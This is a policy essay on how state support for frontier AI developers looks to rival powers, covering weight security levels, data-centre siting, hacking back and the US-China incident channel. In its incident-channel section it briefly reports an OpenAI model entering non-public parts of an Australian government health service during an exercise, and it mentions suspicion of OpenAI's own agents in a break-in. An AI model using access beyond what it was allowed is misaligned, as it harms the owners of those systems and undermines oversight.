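A government that helps its own AI developers has to consider how that help looks from abroad, because a rival could attack out of fear even when the fear is mistaken. Faster building permits are unlikely to frighten rivals, but a secret laboratory that takes over most of the country's chips might, even if its purpose is harmless.

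### Money, computing power and electricity

American developers raise most of their money privately. *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), a paper from the US think tank Brookings, cites forecasts that the largest cloud companies' capital spending will pass a trillion dollars by 2027. Government money matters more to universities, smaller companies and work that earns no profit, such as safety research.

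A rival will want to know what public money buys and who controls it. Chips for university laboratories look like ordinary research funding, but a large cluster reserved for the armed forces could look like a bid for dominance. The government could publish a list of users and forbid anyone to use subsidised chips for an intelligence recursion, though the ban would reassure rivals only if outsiders could verify compliance.

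Public money also gives a government some influence over what developers do. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose setting thresholds for dangerous automation of AI research. If a company crossed one, the government would offer it incentives to move resources from its riskiest research to making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. A government that already paid for chips could do this by changing what it paid for. But they also recommend extending America's lead over China, partly to gain leverage in negotiations, and that recommendation would probably get Chinese officials' attention before the others.

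Helping AI developers get electricity is less likely to provoke an attack. In parts of the United States, a data centre can wait years for a grid connection, and some counties have stopped approving new data centres. Quicker permits and new power lines would help developers, and a rival would probably see them as industrial policy, since factories need them too.

Some developers avoid the wait by building their own power plants beside their data centres. A saboteur could cut the power to such a site without cutting it to a hospital, so an attack would be less likely to kill people and start a war. A rival might therefore be more willing to try it.

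### RAND's five security levels

Leading developers most need a government's help with security, because they face attackers no private company can match. The usual standard for that security comes from the study by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, which counted 38 ways an attacker could reach model weights. RAND (2024) summarised the standard as five levels of protection, each meant to stop a more capable class of attacker than the last. The study describes the attackers roughly as follows.

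| Level | Attackers it should stop | Scale of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for an opportunity | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal organisations and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state hackers on routine operations | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
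| 5 | The most capable states on their top priorities | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

Some attackers are much more likely to succeed than others. For example, Nevo and colleagues estimated that an amateur would have less than a 20 per cent chance of successfully exploiting a known kind of flaw in the software that runs a model, while the most capable states would have more than an 80 per cent chance.

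RAND recommended that developers start by keeping all copies of the model weights on a few closely monitored systems and giving fewer employees access to them. It also recommended hiring outsiders to test their defences by attacking them, watching for disloyal staff and using "confidential computing", which keeps data encrypted even while chips process it. Few developers did these things in 2024, although RAND thought all of them feasible within a year.

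RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 controls, adapted from a US government security standard, to protect against 31 of the most likely routes of attack. A developer could introduce them in six to twelve months.

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below RAND's level 3. According to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, which carries Reuters' account, the claim came from two unnamed people, Reuters could not verify it, and neither company immediately replied. RAND meant its levels as guidelines, not as a pass-or-fail test, so a company's rating also depends on who assesses it and how strictly. One assessor might put a developer with 250 of the 262 controls at level 3, while another might put it below.

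The claim is still believable, because it fits what other specialists have said about lax security at these companies. If it is right, the two companies can probably keep out most criminals but not a foreign intelligence service that makes stealing their weights a priority. RAND estimates that a developer just below level 3 could reach it within a year. The top level will take much longer, because some of the measures it needs were not yet feasible in 2024.

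Governments can help most with levels 4 and 5. A security agency can check job applicants against secret files and find out which employees a foreign service is trying to recruit, which a company cannot do itself. The agency can also lend its own hackers to test the company's defences. There is an economic case for public money too. If a rival state steals a model, the whole country may be less safe, but the company bears only the loss to its own business, so it will tend to spend too little on protection.

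### The hardening dilemma

A rival may not see better security as purely defensive. Hendrycks and colleagues advise against heavy fortification because it may look like a bid for dominance and provoke a more violent attack. Mueller, however, expects protection to make an attack look pointless.

Much of this disagreement is about timing, as an example with invented numbers shows. A rival thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that a project is dangerous, and will know for certain in a year. If the project is dangerous and nobody stops it, the rival loses 100 points. If the rival attacks, it loses 20 points through retaliation and other harm, whether or not the attack works. The rival can attack now, or wait and attack only if the project turns out to be dangerous.

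If an attack has a 60 per cent chance of success, attacking now is worth 0.4 × 0.6 × 100 − 20 = 4 points more than doing nothing. If the chance is still 60 per cent next year, waiting is worth 0.4 × (0.6 × 100 − 20) = 16 points more than doing nothing, so the rival waits. The table shows two other cases.

| State of the project | Chance of success now | Chance next year | Value of attacking now | Value of waiting | What the rival does |
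|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed | 60% | 60% | 4 | 16 | Waits, and attacks later if the project is dangerous |
| Already protected | 20% | 20% | −12 | 0 | Does not attack |
| Protection half built | 60% | 20% | 4 | 0 | Attacks now |

Mueller is right about the second case, and Hendrycks and colleagues have reason to worry about the third. The danger is greatest while the owner is visibly building defences that will soon shut its rivals out. Leaving the project exposed avoids that danger, but a rival may still attack it later.

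With these numbers, the rival still does better to wait as long as an attack next year would have more than a 30 per cent chance of success. If the owner reduced that chance by ten points a year, from 60 to 20 per cent, and the rival's suspicion stayed the same, the rival would never do better by attacking at once. This favours starting early and improving security steadily, before a project looks threatening. But the weights would be easier to steal in the meantime, and a government that expected an intelligence recursion within a year would not have four years to improve security gradually.

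A public standard such as RAND's gives a developer an innocent reason to improve its security. If a company announces that it is working towards level 3, this looks as routine as a bank meeting its regulator's requirements. Rivals would be much more alarmed by sudden emergency measures at one laboratory just after it reports a breakthrough.

### Can a state stop theft without also stopping sabotage?

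RAND designed its security levels to prevent theft, so a government might hope to secure the weights while leaving rivals some way to disrupt a project. Some of the main measures allow this more than others.

| Measure | Effect on theft | Effect on sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping weights on fewer servers | Harder | Possibly easier, since an attacker has fewer copies to destroy |
| Encrypting weights while chips use them | Harder | Little change |
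| Limiting and monitoring staff access | Harder | Harder for insiders |
| Isolating the training network | Harder | Harder for hackers |
| Adding backup power and cooling | No change | Harder |
| Strengthening buildings or adding air defences | Almost no change | Harder for missiles and drones only |

Encryption, which protects against theft, is easy to separate from reinforced concrete, which protects against sabotage. But staff controls and network isolation protect against both, because thieves and saboteurs use the same ways in, and the higher security levels depend on closing those routes.

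Strong network security creates a problem for MAIM. Hackers and insiders carry out the mildest attacks on its escalation ladder, so a project with excellent network security in an ordinary building would leave its rivals few options except missile strikes. A fortified building with poor network security would still let them use milder methods. A government that accepted MAIM's reasoning should therefore worry more about level 5 security than about bunkers, although satellites can detect only the bunkers.

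Level 3 keeps criminals out and leaves capable states a way in, but this compromise is risky because a foreign service that can get in to spoil a training run can also copy the model. No government is likely to accept that risk for long once it considers the model vital. A government that wants to reassure rivals that they could still stop a dangerous project would do better to offer inspections or an agreed way of shutting projects down than to leave the weights poorly protected. Until rivals accept such an arrangement, preventing theft is worth some extra suspicion, because stolen weights also reach people whom neither government controls.

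### Where to build data centres

American companies also build data centres abroad, where some governments offer plentiful energy, quick permits and subsidies. In May 2025 President Trump announced agreements to build frontier AI data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Brookings warns that spies or insiders might find such sites easier to reach, and that the host government could demand data under its own laws or use its control of the site to put pressure on Washington. No agreement with a host can guarantee that a data centre will survive a war, and Iranian drones have already hit Amazon's data centres in the Gulf.

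Iran's state media said the Revolutionary Guards had targeted Amazon's Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence operations. Whether or not that was the real reason, governments could give rivals less excuse to attack civilian sites by keeping military work out of data centres that serve ordinary customers. Companies could also store fewer secrets at sites exposed to attack.

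An attack on a company's overseas site may look less risky than an attack on American soil, because the attacker could hope that Washington would respond mildly. Washington could promise to defend the site, but Brookings points out that this would add to American security commitments, much as dependence on Taiwanese chip factories has.

Brookings does not oppose building data centers abroad. Its paper, partly funded by Google's charitable arm, is about which kinds of computing belong in which countries, which depends partly on how the work is done. Systems that answer customers' questions respond faster when they are nearby, which is a good reason to put them abroad for customers there. Training can happen almost anywhere, so a government that can supply the electricity can encourage companies to keep training and the most valuable model weights at home.

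The Emirati government is reportedly considering splitting up and partly burying its planned campus, which would make it harder to attack. After the Iranian strikes, burying a huge AI data centre looks like a response to drones, whereas in peacetime it could look like preparation for a dangerous project. If the plan goes ahead, it will test the claim, made in support of MAIM, that frontier data centres are too large and hot to bury easily. Brookings cautions that air defences and reinforced buildings are expensive and may not protect a site from repeated attacks by cheap drones or from damage to its power supply.

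At home, local opposition to data centres is already a reason to build them in thinly populated areas, as Hendrycks and colleagues recommend.

### Sharing warnings and testing models

Governments and developers can warn each other about intruders, stolen passwords and software flaws. A developer then learns of a threat before it arrives, and an agency that hears from several companies can recognise a campaign that each saw only in part. Sharing warnings is among the kinds of help least likely to alarm rivals, because it protects a project without making it more powerful.

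But a rival may suspect that the same agency keeps the most useful flaws for its own hackers. A rule that agencies must normally report flaws to the software's maker might reduce that suspicion, because the rival's own users would get the fixes too. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave about 50 partners access to its Mythos model so that they could find and fix flaws, and Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, according to R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026). Chinese users of Firefox also got those fixes.

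Some warnings will worry rivals however carefully a government words them. In early December the US National Security Agency said that unspecified discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption, though not an immediate and widespread one. A foreign official could infer that American spies had learned of a way to break codes before anyone else. Publishing the warning at least gave other countries a reason to start replacing vulnerable encryption.

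Model testing creates a similar problem. An order Trump signed in June 2026 asks developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order is voluntary and applies to models whose hacking ability exceeds a classified benchmark. This early access gives developers expert help in finding dangers and the government time to prepare, but China could reasonably see it as up to a month in which American agencies have the world's best hacking tool to themselves.

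The government could make testing less alarming by assigning it to a civilian body that runs no hacking operations, and by publishing what it tests for and a summary of the results. It could also share its testing methods with China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expects to do so, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. Sharing a test is much less risky than sharing the model, although a test for hacking skill also shows a developer what to train for.

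### Should companies strike back at intruders?

A company that catches someone stealing its weights may want to break into the thief's computers and delete the stolen copy. American law generally forbids this. Bills introduced in Congress in 2017 and 2019 would have allowed limited "hacking back", but neither passed. The White House memorandum of August 2026 lets selected firms attack foreign criminal groups, but only with written government approval for each operation.

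Supporters of a broader right point out that the victim often sees an intrusion first and knows its own systems best. It could act within hours, while a government agency might take weeks. The threat of retaliation might also discourage some thieves.

The main objection is that the company may hit the wrong target. If Hugging Face had struck back on the first day of the July break-in, before even OpenAI suspected its own agents, it might have damaged another American company or the innocent owner of a hijacked server. Even careful companies would make mistakes if they retaliated often. If they identified the right target 90 per cent of the time, the chance of hitting at least one wrong target in 20 independent operations would be 88 per cent.

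An attack on the right computer might not help either, because the thief could already have copied the weights elsewhere. If the thief worked for a foreign state, that state would probably blame the American government for the attack. Written approval makes mistakes less likely, but it makes the government more clearly responsible for the attack.

Companies should therefore leave attacks on foreign systems to the state and concentrate on their own networks, where they can cut off intruders, record their activity and plant decoys. A decoy file of weights that doesn't work wastes a thief's time and gives his government little to complain about. But a file designed to damage his computers would be sabotage, even though he had stolen it.

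### A single state project

The largest step a government could take is to combine its leading developers in one state project. The developers would share chips and receive public money, and the security services would protect them. They would also stop racing each other, which would make it easier to pause if a safety problem arose.

A rival would probably find a single government-run AI project more alarming than any other kind of support. It would see a government taking direct control of AI development and moving the best researchers behind military secrecy, where no one else could use their work. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war from an American project of this kind as high. A single project would also be a more tempting target than several companies, because successful sabotage could set back most of the country's frontier research at once.

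A government could make a single AI project less threatening to rivals by sharing control with allies or limiting the work to safety and defence. A single project would also give inspectors fewer places to visit. But once the project was far ahead, the government could change its mission or exclude the inspectors, and rivals would foresee that. Until rivals had a reliable way to check the project, a government could get many of the same security benefits by helping several developers separately.

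### The US-China incident channel

Accidents and suspicious intrusions will still happen, whatever help governments give. The United States and China have tried several times to set up a way of discussing them. Their first official AI talks, in Switzerland in 2024, went badly. Four participants told the Los Angeles Times in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) that Chinese officials dismissed American worries about runaway AI as theoretical and turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said Beijing naturally saw any American proposal for limits as "a trap". Alarm at the abilities of Mythos led the two governments to revive the idea in May 2026.

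The United States and China held their first AI dialogue during trade negotiations in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). On 25 September, after Trump and Xi met in Washington, the White House announced that the two countries had committed to keep exchanging views on AI's risks and benefits, with another meeting by November, and to set up a channel for AI incidents. The two governments' statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the White House calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term.

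The quoted commitments do not limit AI development or mention sabotage. Before the summit, Trump said he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

In November Bessent said the channel would let either side warn the other promptly of a serious incident. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that officials had still not said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents would count or what should happen after a warning. These omissions matter most when a government has to decide within hours whether an intrusion was an accident. EconoTimes also mentions an incident of the kind a warning might cover. In June an OpenAI model had entered non-public parts of an Australian government health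 statistics service during an internal exercise. If the service had been Chinese, officials in Beijing would have wanted an explanation immediately.

The US and Chinese governments can warn each other about incidents at their AI companies only if the companies report them. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each country would first need to require its companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents are serious enough to share. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested focusing on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. That would exclude an AI agent that quietly entered a rival's training cluster without damaging it, even though the rival could easily mistake the intrusion for the start of sabotage. Governments should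 therefore also report unauthorised access to the other country's AI developers, even if it does no damage.

On 10 November Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that technical talks had taken place but there was nothing to announce (Prokerala's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026)). Six days later Washington restricted remote access to advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Xi still called for closer coordination on AI safety when he met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

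Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed that AI should never take major military actions on its own (Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*). This goes further than the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that it appeared in no written statement after the meeting. It also leaves "major" undefined and would not stop human officers from ordering sabotage.

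Taiwan's United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) that the next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November. There appears to be no public report that it took place. The channel may be useful even if the talks go slowly, but a government should not count on it in a crisis until both sides have practised using it.

### The White House accord and independent evaluators

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary and has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit.

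Audits could help prevent accidents that a foreign government might mistake for attacks. But a rival that feared American intentions would learn little from the accord. It has no Chinese signatories, and its reported terms neither give other governments a right to see an auditor's findings nor limit what American agencies may do with the companies' models.

Independent evaluators could tell outsiders more. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to letting evaluators work inside it, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. In December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, called for evaluators to have access to developers' internal systems so they could check both abilities and safety measures. The companies could withdraw their promises, however. An evaluator may also have to leave its best evidence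 out of the published report, as METR's assessment of Anthropic showed.

Chinese officials might not believe an American evaluator, particularly one that an American company had invited. Two national evaluators could start by applying the same tests to models that both countries have already released and comparing the results. For unreleased models, governments would need ways to confirm a few facts, such as how many chips a training run used, without exposing other information. Fist and colleagues recommend developing such methods now, so that the methods are ready if rivals agree on limits.
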